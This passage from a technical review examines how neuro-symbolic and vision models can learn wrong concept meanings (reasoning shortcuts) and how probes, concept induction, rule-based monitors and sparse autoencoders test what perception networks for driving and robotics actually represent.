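| The same, plus concept labels for scenes with only a pedestrian | 8 |
| Correct actions for all four kinds of scene, both in normal driving and in an emergency | 3 |
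| Correct actions for all four, plus concept labels for all three kinds that require stopping | 0 |

The rules help a network learn the right symbols when few combinations of symbols lead to the same answer. If every combination had its own answer, a right answer would require the right symbols. A plain "or" of two symbols gives little guidance because three of the four combinations give the same result.

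More varied data help up to a point, because a wrong meaning then has to fit more cases. Adding more images, however many, would not rule out the 26 wrong meanings in the second row, because the new images would show the same four kinds of scene with the same actions.

Concept labels directly fix what the symbols mean, but only for the combinations of concepts that someone has labelled. A sufficiently flexible network can learn those combinations and still get the others wrong.

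The network's design can also rule out wrong meanings. If the pedestrian symbol could depend only on the parts of the image that show people, and red_light only on the parts that show traffic lights, none of the 26 wrong meanings would be possible. But building such a network requires already having a way to find people and traffic lights.

Real tasks have too many combinations to count by hand. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program, countrss, that turns the count into a logic problem and gives it to a solver before anyone trains a model. For a rule that combines three symbols with "exclusive or", countrss found 24 mappings that fit when the data covered every combination, and 192 when the data contained only one example.

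### What researchers found when they checked the concepts

Counting shows which wrong meanings the symbols could have, but experiments are needed to find out whether networks learn them. Bortolotti and colleagues assembled rsbench, a set of test tasks with concept labels that can be used for evaluation even when the models train without them.

In one of these tasks, the model is given pairs of handwritten digits and has to learn what each digit is from their sum alone. The digits in each training pair are either both even or both odd. DeepProbLog, a system that connects a neural network to a probabilistic logic program, reached an F1 score of 0.94 for the sums and 0.06 for the digits. Poor vision cannot explain this gap. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) raised DeepProbLog's score for the digits from 0.04 to 0.96 by adding one labelled image of each digit and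 changing how the network uses it.

The most realistic task is BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam photographs labelled with 21 concepts, such as red lights and obstacles, and the four actions forward, stop, left and right. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) trained DeepProbLog on the actions. Its F1 score was 72% for actions and 34% for concepts. It was also very confident about the concepts, with a calibration error of 84%, so users would not have spotted its mistakes by looking for low confidence.

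The 34% probably overstates the problem, since ordinary misdetections lower it too. A distant traffic light is hard to recognise however the network was trained. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train the same network directly on concept labels and see how much better it does.

BDD-OIA consists of fixed photographs, which makes it hard to test a changed rule. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore built SDD-OIA, a synthetic version with the same concepts and actions, in which a program chooses the concepts and then renders a matching 3D street scene. They trained five kinds of model under the normal rules, tested them again under an emergency rule that lets the vehicle cross red lights, and scored them by F1.

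| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions under the emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network built on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Only the first two models apply written rules, so engineers can replace the old rule with the new one only in those two. Both lost accuracy after the replacement, as expected from the ambulance example. DeepProbLog also used only about 14% of the available concept combinations on average, which suggests that it had merged different concepts.

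The other three rows are harder to interpret. The concept bottleneck model predicts concepts and then combines them with learned weights. It had labels for nine concepts in about 700 examples, which may explain why its concept score is the highest. The last two models predict actions directly. The researchers estimated their concepts afterwards from the networks' activations, which they warn can add noise. The network built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, has the lowest concept score but the highest score under the emergency rule, so a concept score is a poor guide to which kind of model will perform best after a change.

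### When a vision-language model supplies the concepts

A vision-language model has already learned words such as "red" and "triangle" from images and text, so it does not have to learn their meaning from the rules. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) used a small model of this kind to name the objects in an image and a logic circuit to apply the rules exactly. Right answers still came from wrong concepts, even though the rules had no part in training the model and it could not have learned a reasoning shortcut from them.

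In one task, the model names the shape and colour of seven objects, and a rule checks whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. The concepts were right 62% of the time and the answers 92% of the time. Two objects with the same shape but different colours are enough to make the answer "no", so a mistake about another object often makes no difference. In the addition task with three digits, where a misread digit nearly always changes the sum, the concepts were right 54.5% of the time and the answers 54.6%.

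The near-equal figures for addition suggest that the researchers counted an image's concepts as right only if all of them were. In that case, about four in five of the seven-object images with at least one wrong concept were still answered correctly.

Chen and colleagues then trained the model to recognise concepts, using labelled images with three objects. On images with seven objects, concept accuracy rose from 62% to 86%, but answer accuracy rose only from 92% to 97%. Anyone monitoring only the answers would have missed most of the improvement, and would also miss most of a decline. The model had 7 billion parameters, and newer models recognise objects much better, but a rule that can give the right answer from wrong concepts will hide some mistakes by any model.

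### What the remedies cost

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy. In the worst case, someone has to label every combination of concepts, and the 21 yes-or-no concepts in BDD-OIA have about 2.1 million combinations. Many are impossible, such as a light that is both red and green, but the dataset has only 16,082 training images. A vision-language model could supply the labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn in their review that such models get even basic concepts wrong, which adds errors to the training data.

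**Several tasks** can share the same symbols. In the count above, adding the correct emergency actions reduced the wrong meanings from 26 to 3. The remaining three only confuse "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", so the pedestrian symbol is always right. In one of the review's digit examples, where the first task is to predict the sum, adding the product as a second task leaves only the correct reading, but adding "is the first digit larger?" instead still leaves a wrong one. Each new task needs its own labels, and some pairs of concepts may have no natural task that separates them.

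A new axiom can sometimes prevent such errors without more labels. The review suggests stating that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. The network can then no longer report red_light in place of a pedestrian who is crossing in front of a green light. This works only if green_light has the right meaning, because a flexible network could also satisfy the axiom by not reporting the green light.

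**Prototypes** make better use of a few labels. For each concept, Andolfi and Giunchiglia average the network's internal representations of a handful of labelled images into a single point, the prototype. The closer a new image's representation is to that point, the more probable the concept. Unlabelled images still train the network through the rules, but the prototypes continue to influence which meaning it learns for each concept.

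This works very well on simple images. On a task with coloured shapes, one labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.25 to 0.94. But the score fell to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 0.42 when two had none.

On BDD-OIA, the researchers labelled all 21 concepts in 126 photographs (2,646 labels). Concept F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.15 are larger than the gain, although the model did merge far fewer concepts than before. Prototypes probably struggle here because they need images of the same concept to have similar representations, and the things labelled "obstacle" have little in common visually, unlike handwritten sevens. The starting score of 0.08 is much lower than the 34% in the BEARS experiment, so the two studies must have used different set-ups, and their results should not be compared directly.

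**Reporting doubt** leaves the wrong meanings in place but warns the user about them. BEARS trains several networks, typically five to ten, to produce the right actions while disagreeing about the concepts as much as possible. One network might report every pedestrian as a red light, and another every red light as a pedestrian. Averaging their outputs gives both symbols a probability of about 0.5, while green_light, on which the networks agree, keeps a high score. The ambulance's planner would then receive a pedestrian probability of 0.5 instead of a confident "no pedestrian".

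A single network that treats its symbols as independent cannot express this doubt properly, as with the carton on one of two shelves, because it would also give some probability to "neither", and so to "proceed".

On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the calibration error for all concepts together from 84% to 58%, and for the concepts that determine "forward" and "stop" from 75% to 14%. An ordinary ensemble, whose members are not specifically trained to disagree about concepts, reduced these errors to 79% and 62%. Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks. The uncertainty from BEARS can also help choose which labels to collect. On a task with coloured shapes, 50 labels chosen this way raised concept accuracy above 90%, while labels chosen at random or by a single network's uncertainty left it at about 75%.

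None of this has solved the problem on realistic images. The review lists ten remedies. Researchers had tried four of them on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes, but none of those four prevented all the reasoning shortcuts. The other six were untested there.

### Can safety rules teach a robot what "near" means?

Despite these results, learning symbols through rules remains attractive in robotics, where one safety rule may involve many relations that nobody wants to label. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUPRO, a system that learns this way. Experts write the safety rules. A pretrained detector finds the objects in a camera image, and a small network estimates how true each relevant statement is, for example that the robot is holding scissors or that a cup is near the edge of a table. A reasoner combines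 these estimates under the rules. The network is trained mainly on whether the scene satisfies each rule, with the error passed back through the reasoner. According to Ye and colleagues, the learned predicates (the symbols for properties and relations) "remain interpretable and reusable".

The training signal alone does not guarantee that symbols have their intended meanings. Suppose a cup counts as unsafe if it is fragile and near the edge of the table. A network could learn to make "near" fire only for fragile cups at the edge, and "fragile" fire for every cup. Every verdict about cups would be right, and the explanation for an unsafe cup would be true. But if an engineer reused "near" in a rule about heavy pans, the symbol might never fire.

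NEUPRO has some protection against this. The detector learned its object classes separately, so the rules cannot change the meaning of "cup" to "person". The method can also use labels for some predicates where they exist, and a predicate that appears in several rules has to fit all of them. How much this helps depends on the rules, and counting the remaining wrong meanings could show it in advance.

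A decisive test would use scenes that the network did not see in training and in which people have labelled every predicate. The scenes would include combinations that the training rules treat alike, such as a sturdy cup at the edge and a fragile cup in the middle of the table. Researchers would report the accuracy of each predicate and of the safety verdicts, and compare both with the same network trained directly on predicate labels. They would then add a rule that needs "near" without "fragile" and test it without retraining the network.

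Success on a new task would be weaker evidence if the task's rules combined the predicates in the same way, because a reasoning shortcut would carry over unnoticed. Training the network several times from different random starting points would also help. If the trained versions give the same verdicts but differ on "near", the rules have not fixed what "near" means, although consistent results for "near" would not prove that its meaning is right. Probes can also be used to check the network's activations instead of its output.

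### Detectors trained on labelled objects

Most detectors that feed an ontology are less exposed to this problem because their training data include a class and a box for each object. Calling a pedestrian a red light therefore counts as an error, even when both would make the car stop. However, the people who labelled the images determine what each class means, and that meaning can still differ from the ontology's definition.

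A labelling guide might put everyone with a bicycle in the class "rider", including someone pushing one over a pedestrian crossing, whom A.U.T.O. would count as a pedestrian. If the mapping step turns "rider" into Bicyclist, the reasoner will wrongly conclude that this person has no right of way. The detector could still score perfectly on its own test images, because their labels follow the same guide. To find the mismatch, someone has to compare the labelling guide with the T-Box, then collect images of the cases where the two differ and label them according to the ontology.

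## Can ontology concepts be read from inside the network?

Most detectors have a class for people but none for legs or faces, so a mapping step that uses only their output cannot assert that a leg is visible. The detectors' inner layers may still carry that information. If engineers could extract it, they could add such assertions to the A-Box, and they might learn why a detector mistook a litter bin for a pedestrian.

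The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that a layer contains information about the concept, but showing that the network used that information to produce its output requires separate evidence.

### How a probe works

To build a probe for "leg", researchers collect images with and without legs, run the trained detector on them and record the activations in one layer. They train the probe on these activations and leave the detector unchanged. Then they test the probe on new images. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) writes the aim as

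e(h(x)) ≈ c(x),

where h(x) stands for the layer's activations on image x, c(x) for whether the concept is present, and e for the probe.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the concept is present if

v · z + b > 0,

where z is the list of activations, v the list of weights and b a constant. Alain and Bengio proposed such probes in 2017 to monitor information about a network's output classes from layer to layer. In 2018, Kim and colleagues applied them to concepts that people choose, such as "stripes". They called v a concept activation vector, because it points from activations without the concept towards activations with it. In the same year, Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec applied a linear probe at each position in a layer, so that it also shows where in the image the concept is.

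Testing probes on new images is essential because a layer usually has far more activations than there are training examples. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes for 148 concepts in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%, where guessing would give 50%.

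Non-linear probes can find concepts that a weighted sum misses, but their success is weaker evidence of what the network has learned. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the extreme case of a layer that simply copies the image. A sufficiently powerful classifier could find legs in the copy because they are visible in the image, although the network would have done nothing to recognise them. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum makes it depend more on work that the network has already done. This restriction does not always reduce accuracy. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), linear and non-linear probes both averaged about 91.5% across 69 concepts.

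### Has the probe found the right concept?

A flexible probe may learn a concept from its training labels instead of finding it in the network. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a study of language models, cites Hewitt and Liang (2019), among others, for this criticism. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task, in which researchers give each word in a vocabulary an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to encode these labels, so if the probe predicts them well, its success on a real concept is weak evidence that the network encodes that concept. *What are They Thinking?* uses a different check, which compresses the activations into fewer numbers so that the probe has fewer weights to adjust.

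A simple probe can also learn something that merely accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe for "horse" and collected pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to separate these pictures from other pictures without horses. Since neither set contained horses, the second probe could learn only features that horse pictures tend to share with others, such as grass. Across the 148 concepts, probes built this way still reached 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two kinds of probe also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated). The similarity between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44.

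High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a probe for "car" responds to cars rather than roads. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes relied less on the surroundings when they also had to match the object's outline.

Schwalbe and colleagues tested how surroundings affect probes by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. They probed seven networks, including the object detectors YOLO and DETR, and measured how well the area each probe marked overlapped with the object. On roads, the overlap was 6.8% lower for cars and 2.3% lower for people than on arbitrary backgrounds. Among machinery, it was 27.5% lower for cars and 6.9% lower for people. The drops on roads are modest, although the researchers call them alarming, and with another way of building the probes the result for people on roads was slightly better than average. Engineers therefore need to test a probe in the surroundings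 where they will use it. If its performance still drops after training on random backgrounds, the weakness may lie in the network itself.

### Does the network use the concept?

Even a perfect probe can find information that does not affect the output. Suppose one activation in a layer, z₁, is high when legs are visible, and another, z₂, is high when something is tall and narrow. The detector calculates its person score from z₂ alone. A probe that uses z₁ will predict legs perfectly, but setting z₁ to zero will not change the person score.

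If nearly every training image with legs also shows something tall and narrow, the probe may put its weight on z₂. Changing z₂ changes the person score, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the detector relies on legs. Researchers therefore have to check both that a direction in the activations affects the output and that it represents the concept they named.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the main challenges of probing: probes detect correlations instead of causal variables. Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), goes part of the way. It calculates whether a small step along v would raise or lower the score of a class k:

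S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v,

where gₖ is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the score for k. The TCAV score is the share of images for which S(x) is positive.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how a step in a probe's "dog" direction changed the scores of all 1,000 ResNet50 classes. The step raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes, which is what an irrelevant direction would give. In several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out. Probes generally get more accurate in later layers, so accurate decoding of a concept in a layer does not guarantee that the probe's direction affects the right classes there.

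TCAV also estimates the effect of a hypothetical small change, and a network can respond quite differently to a large one. Other methods actually change the activations and run the rest of the network. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes two examples. In an image-generating network, removing the units associated with trees produced scenes with fewer trees. In a language model, researchers replaced one neuron's activation with the value it would have had if the subject of the sentence were plural, then measured how the model's prediction of the verb changed. Such experiments can show that information passes through a particular part of the network and affects the output.

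Researchers have also begun to trace how a network computes the activations that a probe uses. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this for language models, because a probe's score shows whether a network encodes a concept but not how. The structure of the traced connections predicted probe accuracy in different layers without using any labels.

### Probes that feed a reasoner

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, connected probes to an ontology. They worked with synthetic pictures of trains and trained three image classifiers, each to recognise one type of train. All three were about 99% accurate. An ontology defines the types, for example:

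- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain
- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain

The classifiers learned only from pictures labelled with the type. The researchers then trained probes, which they call mapping networks, for 11 other concepts in the ontology, using 800 pictures for each. Some probes were a single neuron, and others had three small layers.

They expected to find the concepts relevant to each classifier's task, and they defined relevance formally. A concept C₁ is relevant to C₂ if some set of simple facts does not entail C₂(x) on its own, but does entail it, without contradiction, once C₁(x) is added. Relevant concepts were usually easier to extract. The concept "has an open-roofed wagon" was irrelevant to all three classifiers and could not be extracted from any of them. This works as a control, because a probe that could learn any concept from 800 examples would have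 learned that one too.

There were exceptions. "Has a long wagon" is relevant to type B but was harder to extract from that classifier, probably because other concepts the network had learned made it redundant. "Long train" was irrelevant to type C but easy to extract, because most type C trains in the dataset were long. A network can therefore encode a coincidence in its training data as clearly as a concept relevant to the task.

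The probes generally needed fewer labelled pictures than image classifiers trained from scratch for the same concepts. Many also needed very few activations. One probe recognised an empty train with 99.4% accuracy using two of a network's 10,480 activations.

When the probes classify picture i1 as showing a long train and a freight train, the A-Box contains LongTrain(i1) and FreightTrain(i1). A reasoner derives TypeB(i1) from these two statements and the two axioms above, and the four together form a justification. The researchers generated justifications for 1,000 pictures per classifier and checked whether the concepts in them were right.

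| Classifier | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

"Correct" here means only that the concepts match the picture; the classifier may not have combined them as the axioms do. Replacing the probes with separate image classifiers that gave the same answers would leave the reasoner's justifications unchanged, even though nothing in them would come from the network they are supposed to explain.

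Every picture in the test also showed a train of the type that the classifier was trained to recognise, so the test left out trains that a classifier wrongly accepts. If a classifier wrongly reports type B and the probes get every concept right, there is no justification for type B, because the train doesn't meet the definition. A missing justification could therefore warn of a mistake, but the test didn't measure how well that would work.

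De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that their justifications are plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its output, not necessarily how it did. They compare this to people who make a choice and rationalise it only when asked. They argue that such accounts can still be useful, just as someone who understands a geometric phenomenon could learn to describe it meaningfully in Cartesian or polar coordinates, even if neither matched their original thinking. This is a reasonable defence of explanations meant to help a user understand a picture, but an engineer who wants to know what the network will do with the next picture needs to know how it actually decides.

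### Starting from a neuron

A probe can find only concepts that someone thought to test. Concept induction instead starts with a neuron and searches an ontology for a description of the inputs that activate it. Dalal and colleagues applied it to a layer of 64 neurons in a classifier for ten kinds of scene, such as streets, kitchens and bedrooms.

For each neuron, they formed a set P of images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and a set N of images that activated it to at most 20%. Existing annotations list the objects in each image, and the researchers linked these objects to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. A reasoning program then looked for a class expression E that covers the images in P and excludes those in N. It scored each candidate by

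coverage(E) = (images in P that E covers + images in N that E does not cover) / (all images in P and N).

For one neuron, the best expression was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. To test this label on new data, the researchers downloaded pictures of crosswalks from Google Images. The neuron was active on 88.7% of them and on 28.9% of the pictures downloaded for other labels.

In these percentages, "active" appears to mean any activation above zero. The paper's captions give a threshold of 80% of the maximum, but that cannot be right, because the neuron for "night table" was counted as active on 56% of other pictures, yet its median activation on them was 0.35, compared with 2.50 on pictures of night tables. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) lists several of the same percentages under a threshold of zero. Raising the threshold to 20% reduced the false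 activations of one neuron, labelled "lid and soap dispenser", from 79% to 35% of pictures.

An active neuron may therefore be weak evidence for its concept. If one picture in ten showed a crosswalk, only about a quarter of the pictures that activated the crosswalk neuron would contain one, so an engineer who wrote an assertion into the A-Box whenever the neuron was active would add about three false assertions for every true one.

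Dalal and colleagues accepted a label if the neuron was active on at least 80% of the pictures downloaded for it, then tested whether a further set of pictures for that label activated the neuron more strongly than other pictures did. They report 19 statistically supported labels for concept induction, 12 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect. GPT-4 received lists of the objects in the images, while CLIP-Dissect matches neurons with common English words through a model pretrained on images and text. The counts are meant to include each distinct label once, but the published tables give 18 for concept induction and 14 for GPT-4. GPT-4 produced supported labels for more neurons than concept induction did (25 against 19), but concept induction's labels are more varied and more specific.

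A more specific label is not necessarily more accurate. GPT-4 labelled the crosswalk neuron "street scene". The neuron was active on 92.1% of pictures of street scenes and 29.9% of other pictures, almost the same rates as for "crosswalk". "Street" was one of the ten scenes the network had to recognise. Dalal and colleagues suspect that other parts of a road can activate the neuron. Comparing pictures of the same street with and without the crossing markings would help decide between the labels.

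The networks in these studies and their follow-ups are small and old by current standards. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with another dataset and architecture. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, 29 with statistical support. One was again a crosswalk neuron, active on 81% of crosswalk pictures and 23% of others. But six neurons had the label "snowy mountain", one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognise, so some neurons near the end of a classifier may represent little more than the output class.

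Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, looked at earlier layers and at visual properties such as texture instead of objects. Of 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a property, 27.4% were confirmed on new images. The rate was 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones. Previous work had measured how well networks could classify each dataset from patches that showed mostly background. The datasets with the highest accuracy on these patches did not have more confirmed pairings, so the number of neurons with a confirmed meaning does not indicate whether a network relies on the background.

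*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) applies the same method to sound, labeling neurons in classifiers of musical genres and instruments. Its ontology is a flat list of tags with no hierarchy or other relations. A reasoner can combine these tags but cannot infer that a violin is a string instrument, so the ontology adds little beyond a vocabulary.

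### Checking rules about eyes and legs

For driving, the most developed work of this kind is by Gesina Schwalbe. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), starts from requirements such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". Engineers cannot check this rule against a typical detector's output, which has no class for eyes. Schwalbe therefore adapted Net2Vec to object detectors and used the resulting probes to supply the missing concepts.

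Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, tested the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. They attached probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. For each pixel p, the rule is

IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p).

The rule's truth value depends on the probes' scores for body parts and the detector's own score for a person. In one version of fuzzy logic, an implication from a to b has the truth value 1 − a + ab. If the leg probe gives 0.8 and the detector gives 0.1 for a person, the rule's truth value is 0.28. Subtracting this from 1 gives an alarm score of 0.72. These truth values are confidence scores, so the calculation uses a logic meant for vagueness to handle uncertainty. In practice, ordinary true-or-false logic did almost as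 well once the researchers had tuned the alarm threshold.

This check can expose some missed pedestrians, which do not appear in a trace over outputs. A leg probe might still respond to them, because the inner layers contain information that the detector did not include in its output. The alarm then marks where in the image to look for the missed pedestrian.

An image counted as faulty if missed parts of people filled at least half of a square about as tall as a head, so a small missed person might not count. With EfficientDet, one setting of the monitor found at least 98% of the faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were right. But the monitor scored only 0.70 overall at separating faulty from sound images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so much of the 60% probably reflects how often this detector misses people. A stricter setting may be more useful because at least 95%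 of its alarms were right, although it found only about a tenth of the faulty images.

With Mask R-CNN, the better detector, the monitor added very little. The paper reports that 27.7% of images were faulty, apparently for this detector. At that rate, flagging every image would give an F1 score of 0.43, and the monitor's best score was 0.47.

Weak probes may be part of the reason. In Mask R-CNN, the overlap between the marked and labelled areas was 42% for eyes but 12% for wrists. The images with the worst rule violations still revealed detection errors. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when another object visually split a person, and EfficientDet missed people whose faces were slightly covered. Engineers could collect more training images of such cases.

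Schwalbe and colleagues also tested the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part. This rule could catch false detections, such as a litter bin reported as a pedestrian. Such detections were rare, and the best F1 scores were only 0.25 for Mask R-CNN and 0.12 for EfficientDet.

An ontology specifies how concepts are related, and a network may relate them differently. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) compares two hierarchies of animals. The first comes from a lexical database and follows zoology. The second comes from grouping the concept vectors in a small image classifier, and it reflects how similar the animals' usual backgrounds look. Probes for "dog" and "animal" could both be accurate in such a network even if it represents a dog on a sofa as more similar to a cushion than to a wolf. Schwalbe's thesis therefore includes checks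 of whether related concepts have similar vectors, and whether the network's representation of a person stays the same when irrelevant details such as size change.

### What would explain the litter bin?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation that produced the output. Each of the methods above would give an investigator different information about the litter bin that a detector reported as pedestrian o3.

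| Method | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace over outputs | The warning followed from Pedestrian(o3), other assertions and the axioms | Why the detector reported a person |
| Probe for legs | The activations at the bin resemble those for legs | Whether the person score depended on them |
| Probes with an ontology | The decoded concepts entail the network's answer | Whether the network combined them in that way |
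| Changing the activations | The person score falls when the supposed leg information is gone | Whether that information really stands for legs |

A trace over the detector's outputs is faithful to the reasoner's computation but not to the detector's. Adding a probe extends the trace back to the detector's activations, linking them through concepts to a warning, but doesn't test what the detector's later layers did with those activations.

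To test that link, the investigator could edit the picture so that the bin's supports no longer look like legs and record the activations again. They could then run the detector on the original picture, replacing only the leg-related activations with those from the edited one. If the person score fell from 0.58 to 0.20, while equally large changes in random directions left it near 0.58, that would be good evidence that the detector reported a person partly because of those activations. If the score did not fall, the legs could still have mattered, because the network may carry the same information in other neurons. Repeating the test on other bins, and on real pedestrians whose legs are hidden, would show whether the finding extends beyond one picture.

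## How does this compare with features the network is found to have learned?

Suppose the detector reported the litter bin as a person because of a reflective strip like those on safety vests. A probe for legs would not reveal this. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that rewrites a network's activations as a few active features out of thousands. It learns these features without concept labels, so nobody has to choose a concept to test for in advance. People work out afterwards what each feature means.

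### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the network on many images, record one layer's activations and train the SAE on them, leaving the network unchanged. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck et al., 2025) describes the basic version. Let a be the list of activations for one image.

1. The encoder calculates how active each feature is: f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ). Each feature is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.
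2. A sparsity constraint keeps most features at zero. It can be a penalty on the total feature activation, or a rule called TopK that keeps only the k largest values.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activations: â = W_d f + b_d. Every feature has a fixed direction (a list of numbers), which the decoder multiplies by the feature's activation before adding everything up.
4. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the loss ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets how heavily the sparsity penalty counts.
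5. People look at the images that activate a feature most and name it. If they all show tennis rackets, the name is "tennis racket".

There are usually many more features than activations. Most SAEs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) turned 768 activations into 6,144 features, with at most 64 active for any image. The extra features are there because a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting unrelated concepts share neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. For example, one well-known neuron in an image model was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A larger set of features could separate the two.

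Each row of the encoder does the same arithmetic as a linear probe, but it is learned without labels. An active feature, like an accurate probe, therefore doesn't show that later layers use the information.

The reconstruction is also incomplete. In Grandien and colleagues' experiments, standard SAEs left about 11% of the variation in CLIP's activations unexplained. The figure was about 20% for DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and 19% for Gemma-4 E2B, which processes images and text. Anything the network encodes only in the unexplained part is missing from the features.

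### Vocabulary first or features first

With an ontology, experts define "pedestrian" before engineers look for pedestrians in the perception output. An SAE finds features first and people try to name them afterwards, but some never get a sensible name. According to Lee and colleagues, methods that discover concepts without labels are designed to cover what the network has learned, but some of the concepts may mean nothing to people, and someone still has to label them.

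An SAE thus postpones the labelling. At two minutes per feature, a person would need about 200 hours to name 6,144 features. Programs can name them faster but make mistakes. One program gave the name "asheville" to a feature that was mainly active for birds flying against an open sky.

Even a carefully chosen name describes only the images that activate the feature most. A feature whose top images all show pedestrians might also be weakly active for empty pavements. If a rule used that feature as its Pedestrian symbol, the symbol would have the wrong meaning, much as in a reasoning shortcut.

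### Testing features against WordNet

Olson and colleagues measured how often features match concepts people already use. They trained SAEs on all 40 layers of DINOv2 with photographs from ImageNet. ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns from specific to general. For example, a Pembroke corgi is a corgi, and a corgi is a dog.

For each feature, let C be the set of ImageNet classes on which it is active. Let h be the most specific WordNet concept that includes all of them, and L(h) the set of all ImageNet classes under h. The score is

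coverage = |C| / |L(h)|.

ImageNet has two classes of whale, the grey whale and the killer whale. A feature active on exactly these two has a coverage of 2/2 = 1. If it were also active on one class of warship, h would have to be broad enough to include both whales and ships. Hundreds of classes fall under such a concept, so coverage would drop almost to zero. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure penalizes a feature heavily for one stray class. It is also lenient on a feature active on only one class, which automatically scores 1.

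Of 491,520 features across all layers, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the 61,440 numbers in DINOv2's own layer outputs. The clearest matches came late in the network. Layer 36 had 90 features that each perfectly covered a concept with several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships.

These matches are far more common than chance would produce, but they account for only about one feature in a thousand overall, and under 1% in layer 36. The other features may still be meaningful. A clear feature for grass or wheels would score badly because it would be active on classes from all over WordNet. An investigator might care most about such features, since a detector that relies on grass to recognise animals could miss an animal on a road.

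The features also depend on the images the SAE learned from. When Olson and colleagues trained a classifier on the features instead of DINOv2's activations, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 61.8% on photographs chosen to be difficult, but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions. An SAE trained on ordinary street scenes might likewise lack features for unusual ones.

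### Feature absorption

Matching single concepts leaves out the relations between them, which a reasoner depends on. Grandien and colleagues therefore drew up requirements for a hierarchy of features. In their example, the general feature "tennis" has more specific features beneath it, such as "tennis racket" and "tennis serve".

- Each feature should stand for something that people can understand.
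- A child should be more specific than its parent, and the children of one parent should resemble each other.
- Whenever "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" should be active too, and on average at least as strongly.
- When "tennis" is active, at least one of its children often should be.
- The more active the children are, the more active "tennis" should be.

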